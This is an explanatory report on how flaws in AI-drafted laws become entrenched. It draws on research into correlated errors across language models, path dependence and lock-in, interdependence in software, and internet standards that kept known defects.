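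People have often found flaws of this kind by comparing one place with another. Such comparisons become less useful if many governments draft with the same few models, which researchers call *algorithmic monoculture*. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organization separately and still make society worse off, because they all fail in the same cases.

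Switching to another company's model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Investigating every disagreement between two models would therefore reveal about 40 percent of the cases where both were wrong, instead of 67 percent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Models that graded other models also tended to mark an answer as correct when they had made the same mistake, so a ministry that asks a second AI system to review a draft may get a less independent check than it expects.

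These results come from exam questions rather than statutes, and the size of the effect depends on the baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that claims of excessive agreement depend on this choice, since some questions are hard for nearly every model. Human drafters also copy each other and make the same mistakes. Whatever the cause, two drafts with the same flaw will look equally sound to a reviewer. If five countries adopted the exit rate, a table comparing them would rank them by the wrong measure, and the country that pushed the most people into giving up might come first.

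Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think that such worries are overstated. They argue that employers all using one hiring algorithm doesn't change how many people are without jobs, because the number of jobs stays the same. This is less reassuring for benefits, because they usually go to everyone who meets the conditions. A bad condition that many agencies share can therefore shut out more people. They also argue that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect, because investigators can trace outcomes to it. This argument applies better to benefits. If one country found out what its exit rate was counting, the other four would know where to look, although each would still have to amend its own law.

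## Path dependence and lock-in

People who know that a rule is flawed may still leave it alone. Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s, when some asked why buyers would stay with one technology if another was better. Their explanation is that many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, so an early lead can be hard to overturn even if it arose by chance. Critics replied that markets have ways to escape bad standards, but some of those ways don't exist in government.

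### How chance can pick the winner

The standard model comes from economist Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), explains how it works. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B.

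| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type buyer | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S-type buyer | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology. The a and b terms are what each type of adopter thinks the technologies are worth on their own, and r and s are the value that each earlier adopter adds. If r and s are positive, the technologies have *increasing returns*. This often happens because makers learn from use and improve the product.

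At first all buyers follow their own taste. A's lead over B grows by one when an R-type arrives and shrinks by one when an S-type arrives, like the running score in a series of coin tosses. But an S-type will choose A if A is far enough ahead:

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s

Suppose each type values its favorite technology at 12 and the other at 10, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. The threshold is then 2 / 0.1 = 20. Once A is more than 20 buyers ahead, S-types choose it too, and every later buyer adds to its lead. The reverse happens if B gets more than 20 ahead. If each buyer is equally likely to be either type, one technology will eventually get that far ahead, after a little over 400 buyers on average. Someone who knew every buyer's tastes but not the order of arrival could predict that one technology would take over, though not which one.

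Arthur calls this result lock-in. A small subsidy for B could change the outcome early on, but not once A is well ahead, because the gap in value keeps growing. A subsidy large enough to overcome A's lead would drive A out instead.

Lock-in depends on returns continuing to increase. If the benefits of having more users level off early enough, competing technologies can both survive. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, for example, shared the market until the 1920s because one was more efficient and the other could handle a wider range of cotton.

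### A better standard that nobody adopts

In Arthur's model, buyers gain nothing from people who adopt a technology after them. A shared standard, such as a file format, is different because every new user also benefits the existing ones. Suppose standard A is worth 10 on its own, B is worth 14, and each fellow user adds 0.01 to either. If 1,001 people use A, each has 1,000 fellow users and gets 10 + 10 = 20. Someone who switches to B alone gets only 14, even though each person would get 14 + 10 = 24 if everyone switched.

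Each user is therefore right to stay with A as long as the others do, even though all of them would be better off with B. Switching is worthwhile only if users coordinate it and each has to spend less than 4 on moving (the switching cost). If the switching cost is 5, they should stay with A, although they would have done better to start with B.

Users don't all have to move at once. If switching is free, B is better for each remaining user once more than 300 people have moved. If switching costs 3, that number rises to 450. With free switching, an organizer could compensate the first 300 people for what each lost at the moment they moved. This would cost about 900 in total, and the group would end up about 4,000 better off.

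Governments can act more directly by ordering everyone to switch at once. Arthur imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers gradually settle on one side of the road. Small payments to individual drivers would not get them to change sides later, but a government could set a date on which everyone had to. Parliament could likewise order all nineteen systems in the benefits case to adopt a new definition of a settled household. Lack of coordination is therefore a good explanation for why a standard that nobody controls might survive, but a weaker one for laws, where we need to explain why a body that could coordinate the change chooses not to.

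### The dispute over the keyboard

Economic historian Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) gives the most famous real example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent about six years improving an early typewriter and rearranged its keys so that the metal arms carrying the letters would not jam. The gun maker Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival designs were appearing that avoided the jamming problem altogether.

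Then touch typing arrived, adapted from the start to Remington's keyboard. David argues that three conditions turned this small advantage into lock-in. First, keyboards and typists' skills were useful only together. Second, as more typists learned QWERTY, it became cheaper for offices to use, which gave later typists a reason to learn it too. Third, typists could not easily unlearn a layout, but manufacturers could cheaply rearrange their keys, so the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY between 1895 and 1905.

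In the 1930s August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a keyboard layout that was supposed to be much faster than QWERTY. The economist Paul David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. He concluded that the industry had standardized on "the wrong system".

Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, checked the evidence and found almost nothing to show that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout (*The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990). In Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), they described getting the Navy report from a group called Dvorak International after several major libraries had failed to find it. In the report, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout became 75 percent faster, while 18 who trained on QWERTY became 28 percent faster.

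However, the report measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but for the QWERTY group it averaged the first four tests and the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. They also learned that Dvorak, who held the patent, had reportedly run the experiment himself.

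A 1956 study for the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, reached the opposite conclusion. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days of four-hour sessions to type as fast on Dvorak's layout as they had on QWERTY. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. This study was also small, but its comparison was much fairer.

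QWERTY's origin was less accidental than David suggested. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) examined about 600 letters and records connected with Sholes and his business partner. They argue that the layout separated letters that often occur together inside the machine to prevent jams. In the text of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, letters that would be neighbors inside the machine follow each other 146 times with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout.

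Galbraith and Kay go further and argue that QWERTY's survival isn't path dependence at all, because computer users can now change their layout for free and hardly any do. This is less convincing, because even with free software, users would have to retrain and would still find QWERTY on most other people's computers. Sholes himself wasn't fully satisfied with the layout and, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Do Keyboards Have the QWERTY Layout?*, filed a patent application for a different one in 1889.

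The evidence favors Liebowitz and Margolis's view that QWERTY is not an expensive mistake. In a 1973 study, one of the more favorable to Dvorak's layout, six typists were 2.6 percent faster after 104 hours of training. At that rate, someone who typed for four hours every working day would need more than four years to recover the time spent on training. Even this may overstate the benefit of switching, since the study didn't test how much the same training would have improved their speed on QWERTY. David's narrower claim, that the layout's history helps explain why people still use it, is better supported. Sholes designed the layout for a machine whose metal arms could jam, and modern keyboards still use it even though they have no such arms.

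### Three degrees of path dependence

The keyboard dispute mixed up several claims, which Liebowitz and Margolis separate into three degrees of path dependence in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. The example of standards A and B can illustrate all three.

| Degree | Claim | Version of the example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice has lasting effects but does no harm | B is also worth only 10, so nobody would gain by switching |
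| Second | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that when they made it | People discover that B is worth 14 after they have all adopted A, and switching costs 5 |
| Third | People know of a better option that they could feasibly adopt, but don't adopt it | Everyone knows that B is worth 14, switching costs 3, someone could organize the move, and they all stay with A |

Almost everything durable shows first-degree path dependence, and second-degree cases are unavoidable because people can't see the future. Only the third degree is an inefficiency that someone could correct. It also includes cases in which people passed up a better option, even if switching to it is no longer worthwhile. Liebowitz and Margolis accuse other economists of using the many examples of the weaker degrees to make the third seem common.

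Liebowitz and Margolis expect third-degree cases to be rare in markets because whoever fixes one can make money. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, although B would be better for everyone if more than 30 people used it. Arthur concludes that everyone will choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that buyers would choose B if they understood the payoffs and expected enough others to do the same. Otherwise, the owner of B could subsidize the first buyers and recover the money from later ones.

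Home video recorders are their main example of a market in which the early leader lost. Sony began selling Betamax machines in 1975. Rival VHS machines reached American shops two years later and could record for four hours, twice as long as Sony's. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Laboratory evidence supports the same view. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, whose experiments are described in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), found no cases in which participants in a market stayed with an inferior product.

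Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of organizing a change as part of the cost of switching. This is reasonable, since organizing takes effort, but it weakens their test by making third-degree path dependence very hard to prove. Whenever people fail to fix something, an economist can say that fixing it must have cost too much.

They also compare total gains with total losses, regardless of who gains and who loses. Suppose correcting the benefits definition would cost the government 500 million and be worth 300 million to claimants. By this standard the country should leave the definition alone, even though ministers never wanted claimants in need to give up. Some people would reject that standard, because money matters more to someone who has very little. But if the correction really would do more harm than good, leaving the flaw in place is a regrettable choice, not a failure of government.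 The worrying cases are corrections that would do more good than harm but still don't happen.

### Why politics may be worse than markets

Liebowitz and Margolis are more cautious about governments, and say in an encyclopedia entry, *Path Dependence* (Margolis and Liebowitz, 1998), that less is known about path dependence outside markets. Their usual remedy requires an owner who can profit from the better option, as the makers of VHS did, but no one owns the definition of a settled household or would get rich by replacing it.

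The political scientist Paul Pierson argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that politics is especially prone to self-reinforcing choices, partly because political change usually requires collective action. Someone who dislikes a benefits law can't just replace it as they would a phone, and has to find many allies to change it. Claimants who gave up on the paperwork are scattered and don't know about each other, while the agencies and banks that use the data are already organized.

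Power also tends to reinforce itself. A market leader still has to attract customers, but a party or agency that wins a political fight can use its new authority to change the rules in its favor. In the benefits case, for example, the banks might ask for a legal right to the data, which a later reformer would then have to take away.

Politics is also opaque. A company that makes a bad product will usually see its sales fall, but governments often have no comparable signal, and people can disagree for years about whether a policy works. The benefits ministry had a clear signal, the exit rate, but it was misleading.

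Finally, politicians have short time horizons. Suppose a correction costs 100 now and saves 15 a year. Over ten years it saves 150, but a minister who expects to leave office in three years counts only 45 of those savings. If each minister reasons this way, a correction that would pay for itself within seven years may never happen.

Besides these four reasons, Pierson points out that formal institutions resist change, often by design. This can be useful. Liebowitz and Margolis cite the economist Oliver Williamson's suggestion that politicians may deliberately make a redistributive bargain hard to change so that it binds the parties. A pension promise, for example, would be worth little if the next government could easily cancel it.

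*Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) identifies a further source of resistance inside organizations. It compares an organization's internal codes and channels of communication to long-lasting equipment. Staff cannot work together without them, and people coordinate by relying on expectations formed from past experience. Thousands of officials may have learned what "settled" means on a form, and a new definition would make some of that knowledge useless.

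If Pierson is right, timing matters a lot. He illustrates this with an urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw raises that color's share from one-half to two-thirds. Once the urn holds 500 balls of each color, another draw changes each share by only about 0.05 percentage points. By the same logic, a flaw in an AI-drafted law would be easiest to correct in the law's first few years, before many other systems rely on it.

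Pierson identifies features of politics that make lock-in more likely, but he doesn't measure how often it happens. He also uses "path dependence" only for processes that reinforce themselves. He acknowledges that events can instead provoke a reaction in the opposite direction, but treats this as a different kind of process. South Africa's automated grant vetting, which led to a lawsuit, is an example of such a reaction. Anyone who looked only for path dependence in Pierson's sense would therefore miss many of the cases in which politics corrects itself.

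### Persistence, path dependence, entrenchment and lock-in

Lasting a long time shows only *persistence*, not lock-in. Laws against drunk driving persist because drunk driving is still dangerous, and countries with very different histories have adopted similar laws. Galbraith and Kay warn that what looks stuck may just be changing slowly.

A process is *path dependent* only if a different start could have led to a different result. Arthur mentions a 1433 clock in Florence's cathedral whose hands turned anticlockwise. That convention died out after about 1550, but if more clockmakers had followed it, people today would probably find clockwise hands strange. No one is worse off because clocks run clockwise, so nothing needs correcting. *The economics of path-dependence in industrial organization* (Antonelli, 1997) defines path dependence as a process in which small events have lasting consequences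 that people can still modify to a limited extent.

*Entrenchment* involves both a flaw and a history. The benefits system is entrenched by year twenty, but a minister with a large majority and several years until the next election might still decide to correct it.

Economists usually mean something much weaker by *lock-in* than permanence for practical purposes. VHS had locked in the home video market by the mid-1980s in Arthur's sense, since new buyers had little reason to choose anything else. It still disappeared within a few decades, because DVDs and then streaming offered much more than a slightly better tape. A flawed law could also disappear this way. A government that replaced its whole benefits system to save money might drop the exit rate without intending to correct it, although it could also copy the old definition into the new system.

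## How interdependence makes a flaw costly to remove

In the benefits case, each minister who asked what a correction would cost got a higher estimate than the last. The estimates rose because other organizations had built more on top of the definition of a settled household, even though the definition itself was no worse. This increased interdependence, the degree to which changing one part of a system forces changes in others. People often confuse interdependence with tight coupling, which has more to do with how fast failures spread.

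### Fast failures and expensive changes

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea of tight coupling after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents*, he argues that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents whatever precautions engineers take, partly because each new safeguard adds complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

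Two conditions make such accidents likely, according to PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a US government page on patient safety. One is complexity, meaning that no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. The other is tight coupling, meaning that a process must finish within a certain time once it has begun. *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes Perrow's description of tight coupling: "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items".

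The benefits system is loosely coupled, since a housing official could leave a file open for another month without breaking anything. But it is also highly interdependent, because changing one definition would mean altering nineteen systems. The argument about entrenchment depends only on interdependence. Tight coupling may even work against entrenchment, because people notice a failure that spreads in minutes, whereas the harm to claimants went unnoticed for a decade. However, tight coupling does make some repairs harder, since operators can't easily pause the system to replace part of it.

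Software researchers add to the confusion by using "tightly coupled" for parts with many dependencies, which is closer to interdependence.

### What crosses the walls

In most systems, some parts are more interdependent than others. In 1962 the economist Herbert Simon described many systems as *nearly decomposable*, meaning that they consist of groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within each room will be about equally warm after a few hours, but the rooms will take days to reach the same temperature as one another. Each room behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it responds only to the other rooms' overall temperature, not to individual cubicles.

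Government departments are similar. The housing agency can redesign its internal forms without affecting the health ministry, so a flaw in those forms is easy to fix. A flaw in the definition of a settled household is harder to fix because other departments use that definition too.

The philosopher William Wimsatt calls the result *generative entrenchment*. Wimsatt and Schank (2004), in *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, define it as how much depends on a part, directly or through other parts. They were writing about evolution, where a mutation in a gene that many others rely on will probably do damage somewhere. In the simplest models, the chance that changing a part will be an improvement falls exponentially with the number of parts that depend on it. If each dependent part had a 95 percent chance of tolerating a change, independently of the others, changing a part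 with nineteen dependents would cause no trouble about 38 percent of the time (0.95^19).

Unlike mutation, a ministry can plan, so it can find the nineteen systems and change them all on the same day. Planning avoids much of the risk of breaking something, but the ministry still has to adjust everything that depends on the flaw.

Engineers can sometimes avoid even that. Wimsatt (2019), in *Articulating Babel*, describes how IBM replaced the vacuum tubes in its 709 computer with transistors. The new machine, the 7090, came out a year later, cost half as much and ran six times faster. It was logically identical to the old one, so existing programs still worked. A ministry could likewise replace all the software behind its benefits system without disturbing the banks. But it can't correct the definition that way, because the banks use the definition itself.

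### Counting dependents with a matrix

Engineers map these relationships with a *design structure matrix*, a table that shows which parts of a system depend on which others. *Hidden Structure* (Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, 2014) gives an example with six parts. In the version below, the parts have invented roles from the benefits case. Each row shows what one part depends on.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Total |
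|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: housing budget | self | direct | direct | indirect | indirect | indirect | 6 |
| B: forecast of building costs | – | self | – | direct | – | – | 2 |
| C: register of available homes | – | – | self | – | direct | indirect | 3 |
| D: price index | – | – | – | self | – | – | 1 |
| E: program that closes rent files | – | – | – | – | self | direct | 2 |
| F: definition of a settled household | – | – | – | – | – | self | 1 |
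| Total | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 15 |

To find the indirect links, an analyst writes the direct links as a matrix M, with a 1 for each link and 0 elsewhere. M² then shows the chains with two steps, and M³ those with three. Part i depends on part j, directly or indirectly, if the entry in row i and column j of

I + M + M² + M³

is above zero. The identity matrix I is there because every part depends on itself. This example has no chains longer than three steps.

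The *propagation cost* is the number of filled cells divided by the total number of cells, here 15/36, or 42 percent. It measures the average share of the system that a change to a randomly chosen part could affect, not how much money the change would take.

Definition F affects three other parts, because E uses it, E feeds the register of homes, and the register feeds the budget. An official who asked which programs use F would hear only about E.

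Suppose the ministry starts adjusting the definition to fit the housing budget, so that F depends on A. This single new link creates a loop in which A, C, E and F all depend on one another, and it raises the propagation cost from 42 to 75 percent.

Loops like this are common in software. Baldwin and colleagues examined 1,286 releases of 17 programs and found that two-thirds had one dominant loop, which they call the core. On average, the core contained 16 percent of a program's files, and these were often scattered. In one version of Linux, 118 core files were spread over eight of the ten main directories, so programmers could not have found the core by looking in one place.

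But interdependence doesn't always increase as a system grows. The core's share of the program rose in only two of the 17 cases and stayed flat in eight. Developers can also reduce interdependence deliberately. In 1998 a redesign of Mozilla, a set of internet programs, cut its core from 680 files to 223.

### Do heavily used parts last longer?

*The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2007) tracked a commercial program through six releases over 15 years. Between the third and fourth releases, its developers dropped 4 of the 357 core files (1 percent) and 131 of the 762 files with few links to or from other files (17 percent).

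Whether a file survived seemed to depend more on how many other files used it than on how many it used. Between the second and third releases, 10 of the 14 files that many others relied on survived, compared with 11 of the 57 files that relied on many others.

Core files might last longer simply because they do more important work. MacCormack and colleagues reply that developers should then have more reason to replace them with better versions. This is only partly convincing, because developers can improve an important file without replacing it. The core files did keep changing. The researchers estimate that, in the last release, a core file had a 52 percent chance of gaining new links unrelated to added or removed features, compared with 2 percent for a file with few links. A file's survival therefore doesn't show that its flaws survived. The study covers only one product, although the researchers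 report similar results, of varying strength, for other software.

### A window that closes

A simple model shows how growing interdependence could entrench a flaw. Suppose a flaw costs the public 2 million a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, those losses continued forever are worth 2 million / 0.05, or 40 million today. Fixing the flaw costs 4 million plus 20,000 for each dependent system. There are 100 dependents at first, and their number grows at a continuous rate of 40 percent a year, so after t years the fix costs

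4,000,000 + 20,000 × 100e^(0.4t)

This reaches 40 million at 1,800 dependents, after ln(18) / 0.4, or about 7.2 years. From then on, the fix costs more than it saves. The last column below is based on a different assumption, that each dependent adds 20,000 a year to the harm.

| Year | Dependents | Cost of fix (millions) | Harm avoided if harm is constant (millions) | Harm avoided if harm grows with dependents (millions) |
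|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 739 | 19 | 40 | 296 |
| 7.2 | 1,800 | 40 | 40 | 720 |
| 10 | 5,460 | 113 | 40 | 2,184 |

With constant harm, a government would still have good reason to fix the flaw if it discovered it in year five, but not if it discovered it in year eleven. The growth rate of the number of dependents matters more than the cost of each adjustment. Halving the cost per dependent keeps the fix worthwhile until year 9.0, while halving the growth rate keeps it worthwhile until year 14.5. If growth stops before the number of dependents reaches 1,800, the fix always remains worthwhile.

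Few legal definitions would gain dependents this quickly for long. The definition in the benefits case had only nineteen after ten years. With the model's other figures, fixing it would stop being worthwhile only if each dependent cost about 1.9 million to adjust. Adjusting a large government computer system could cost that much, but the flaw in the benefits case would then be entrenched by a few very expensive dependents rather than thousands of cheap ones.

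### When the harm grows too

The assumption that the harm stays constant is also doubtful, because a system that uses a flawed definition often does damage with it. When the housing agency starts closing rent files for "settled" households that have no income, the flaw becomes both harder to repair and more harmful to leave in place.

If each dependent adds 20,000 a year to the harm, that harm is worth 400,000 over time, twenty times what it costs to adjust the system. The window then never closes, and the case for fixing the flaw gets stronger every year. More generally, once a fix is worthwhile, new dependents can make it stop being worthwhile only if

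c > w / r

where c is the cost of adjusting one more dependent, w is the yearly harm it adds and r is the discount rate. With the figures above, the window stays open as long as each new dependent adds at least 1,000 a year in harm. This calculation counts only the dependents that already exist. A government that expected more would have even more reason to act early.

Some dependents add to the work of removing a flaw without adding much to the harm it does. A statistical yearbook that prints the number of settled households would need revised tables and new footnotes, but the old tables would harm few people. A flaw is more likely to become entrenched if most of its dependents are like the yearbook than if most are like the housing agency.

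A flaw can also become entrenched because the organization that would pay for the repair bears little of the harm. Suppose each dependent adds 20,000 a year in harm, but the ministry that would pay for the whole fix bears only 4 percent of it, perhaps through complaints and appeals. The ministry's share comes to 16,000 per dependent over time, less than the 20,000 it would cost to adjust each one. The ministry therefore never has a financial reason to act, even though the public would gain far more than the fix costs.

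Growth in the number of dependents can make a fix more worthwhile. If the ministry bore 10 percent of the harm, a fix would not be worthwhile for it at first, but would become so after about 1.7 years, once there were more than 200 dependents. Entrenchment therefore requires either repair costs that grow faster than the harm or a split between the people who would pay for the repair and the people who suffer. The split is the more worrying explanation in the benefits case, because claimants who gave up bear most of the harm.

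The year 2000 problem shows that an entrenched flaw can be removed when there is no such split. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would have confused 2000 with 1900. Wimsatt cites this as an example of how expensive an entrenched choice is to change. Organizations had to rewrite huge amounts of software and buy new computers, but they did it. Each faulty program added to both the repair bill and the potential damage, much of which would have fallen on the organizations that owned the programs. They also had a deadline that nobody could postpone, and the benefits ministry has no such deadline.

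### Dependents that nobody has counted

The model assumes that someone knows how many dependents there are. The number can be hard to determine because programmers routinely build on free packages that themselves build on other packages, as two well-known software failures show.

In March 2016 a programmer withdrew a package called left-pad from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code. Its 11 lines added spaces or other characters to the start of a piece of text. Thousands of projects relied on it, many through other packages, and their automatic builds began to fail within minutes. Tight coupling let the failure spread, but the repair was easy. npm restored the package in about two and a half hours, and developers didn't have to redesign anything. The company then protected dependent projects by making it harder for authors to withdraw packages that others use.

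Log4j, a free program that records what other software does, was much harder to deal with. In December 2021 its maintainers disclosed a flaw that let attackers take over a computer by getting it to record a certain line of text. They released a first patch within days and several more over the following weeks. But Google's security researchers counted more than 17,000 affected packages in the main public collection of Java code, most of which relied on Log4j only through other packages. Many organizations had to search for their copies before they could update them. A US government review board reported in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response, more than 16 years of work for one person. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

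Even so, Log4j is only partial evidence for entrenchment. Organizations that knew they were using it had a strong reason to update, since attackers could break into their own computers. The vulnerable copies that remained were more likely to be in systems that nobody maintained, or whose owners didn't know Log4j was in them.

The benefits ministry could have more trouble than the Log4j maintainers. A software package usually comes with a list of the packages it uses, but a bank that buys the settled-household data may combine it with other records and sell the resulting score to a landlord. The landlord then depends on the definition without having heard of it.

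### Whether AI agents add dependencies or record them

AI agents, which can carry out long tasks such as writing and connecting programs, could change how many dependents there are and how many of them people know about. If connecting two systems takes an afternoon instead of six months, agencies will probably connect more of them. An agent could also search every program in a ministry for uses of a definition. Part of this search is already automated. MacCormack and colleagues used an ordinary commercial tool to extract the links between files.

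Agents may also copy code instead of linking to it. An agent can easily write its own version of left-pad, and a program with its own copy would keep working if the original disappeared. Wimsatt and Schank expect duplication to reduce entrenchment for this reason. But copying makes a flaw harder to remove. If twenty agencies each have their own copy of a bad definition, correcting one leaves the other nineteen unchanged, and a list of links won't show where those copies are.

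Better records of which systems depend on a flawed one would not always encourage repairs. Finding another forty would raise the estimated cost of the repair, which could discourage officials from approving it, at least until someone also measured the harm those forty systems were doing. Records are most useful early, when few systems depend on the flaw and officials can still decide not to add more.

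In the constant-harm version of the model, faster growth in the number of dependents could easily outweigh cheaper repairs. If agents raised the growth rate from 40 to 60 percent a year and halved the cost of adjusting each dependent, the window would close after 6.0 years instead of 7.2. They would have to cut that cost by about three-quarters to keep the window open for 7.2 years.

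## Technical standards that outlived their known defects

Far more depends on internet and telephone standards than on the benefits definition, and their histories show roughly when engineers recognized each defect and when a fix became available. Four of these standards still had well-known defects in 2026.

| Standard | Defect | Known by | Remedy available | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
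| IPv4, for internet addresses | Too few addresses | 1990 | 1998 | Between 42 and 50 percent of users can use the replacement |
| BGP, for routes between networks | Accepts false routes | Late 1990s | 2012–2013 | About 60 percent of routes have a valid signed record, but many networks don't check |
| SS7, for signals between phone companies | Doesn't verify who sent a command | 2001 | 2001 | Surveillance firms still exploit it |
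| SMTP, for email | Doesn't verify the sender | 2001 | 2006–2012 | Large providers require checks on bulk mail |

### A shortage with a workaround

The internet's designers meant every device to have its own numerical address, but IPv4 allows only about four billion addresses. Its replacement, IPv6, allows far more. A device that uses only IPv4 can't communicate directly with one that uses only IPv6, so networks have to run both during the transition.

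*The IPv6 transition* (2024), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, attributes the delay in moving from IPv4 to IPv6 largely to incentives. IPv6 is no faster or more secure than IPv4, so a company that adopts it pays now to reduce a future address shortage. The company also gains little until other networks and websites adopt IPv6.

Any network could adopt a workaround on its own by using network address translation, which lets many devices share one IPv4 address. By 2024 some 20 billion devices were using about 3 billion addresses, and the price of an address had settled at around $30 to $40, with no sign of a scarcity premium. Google's measure of IPv6 use first reached 50 percent in April 2026. APNIC's own measure, which weights countries by their number of internet users, stood at 42 percent, according to *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026). The trend line APNIC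 drew in 2024 would reach 100 percent in late 2045.

APNIC's 2024 article questions whether finishing the transition matters, since websites now rely more on names than on unique addresses. One reader objected that address sharing has made it hard for devices to reach each other directly and has helped a few large companies dominate the internet. If APNIC is right, address sharing has removed most of the harm. Like address sharing, the minister's emergency fund in the benefits case is a workaround that one party can adopt alone. It would also reduce the pressure for a repair, even if it reached few of the claimants who had given up.

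### Routes that any network can announce

The internet consists of about 74,000 separate networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. BGP has no built-in way to check these announcements, so one network can divert another's traffic by mistake or on purpose.

The main remedy is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that conflict with the record. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that 60.3 percent of routes worldwide matched a signed record in early 2026. Checking is less widespread than signing. *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2 percent did no checking and only 12.3 percent had full protection.

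The White House Office of the National Cyber Director's *Roadmap to Enhancing Internet Routing Security* (2024) notes that the operators who would have to pay for better security often aren't the ones harmed by its absence. A ministry could leave a flawed definition uncorrected for the same reason.

RPKI is also a partial remedy. In August 2026 an attacker diverted traffic meant for Softaculous, a software company whose servers used addresses belonging to the hosting firm Hetzner. Madory (2026) explains in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* that the attacker announced a route to a small block of addresses within Hetzner's larger one. Routers preferred this route because it was more specific. It passed the RPKI check because it falsely named Hetzner as the origin and Hetzner's signed record permitted blocks that small. The attacker then obtained a valid security certificate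 for Softaculous's website and sent some customers a malicious software update.

A stronger standard, BGPsec, would check the whole path, but a single network that hasn't adopted it removes the protection for everyone further along the path. Almost nobody uses it. Servillo and colleagues conclude that remedies networks can adopt one at a time consistently beat better ones that every network must adopt.

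### Phone signals and email

Phone companies use Signaling System 7 (SS7) to connect calls and find customers who are roaming. Its designers in the 1970s assumed that only a small group of trusted companies would have access. In 2001 the body that writes mobile phone standards called the lack of security in SS7 a known weakness and published a way to authenticate messages, but phone companies hardly used it. The sender and the receiver both have to take part to protect a message, and a company that rejected every unprotected message would cut off its own roaming customers.

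Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection* (2026) found two surveillance campaigns that tracked people's locations through phone signaling, and says that such operations can go undetected for years. The attackers in one campaign switched between SS7 and its 4G equivalent, Diameter. Diameter was supposed to be more secure, as CyberScoop notes, but has weaknesses of its own. A new system can therefore have the same flaw as the one it replaces.

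Regulators could force some improvements, but they can also drop their requirements later. DiMolfetta reports in *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (2026) that US regulators adopted telecom security rules after a Chinese hacking campaign and later withdrew them, and that in September 2026 two senators proposed voluntary practices instead.

The 2001 version of email's main standard warned that even fairly casual users could forge a sender's address. Engineers later added three checks. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain such as example.com, DKIM adds a digital signature, and DMARC lets the domain's owner tell recipients what to do with mail that fails the checks. For years many senders skipped them because unauthenticated mail still arrived.

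In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use three email authentication standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Google reported that Gmail users received 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages that year. However, the rules let a domain's owner choose a DMARC policy that asks receiving mail servers to take no action against messages that fail the checks, so forgers can still imitate many domains.

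### When permitted changes fail

Standards often include room for later changes, such as spare values or a version number. But software can come to depend on those parts never changing, a problem engineers call *protocol ossification*. Some of this software runs on middleboxes, devices such as firewalls that inspect or alter traffic between two computers.

TLS, the encryption standard behind secure websites, had a sensible rule for introducing new versions. The browser stated the newest version it supported, and the server chose the newest one they shared. But many servers and middleboxes broke the connection when they received an unfamiliar version number. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, describe how the designers of TLS 1.3 had to abandon the rule. The new version puts an old version number in the original field and its real one elsewhere.

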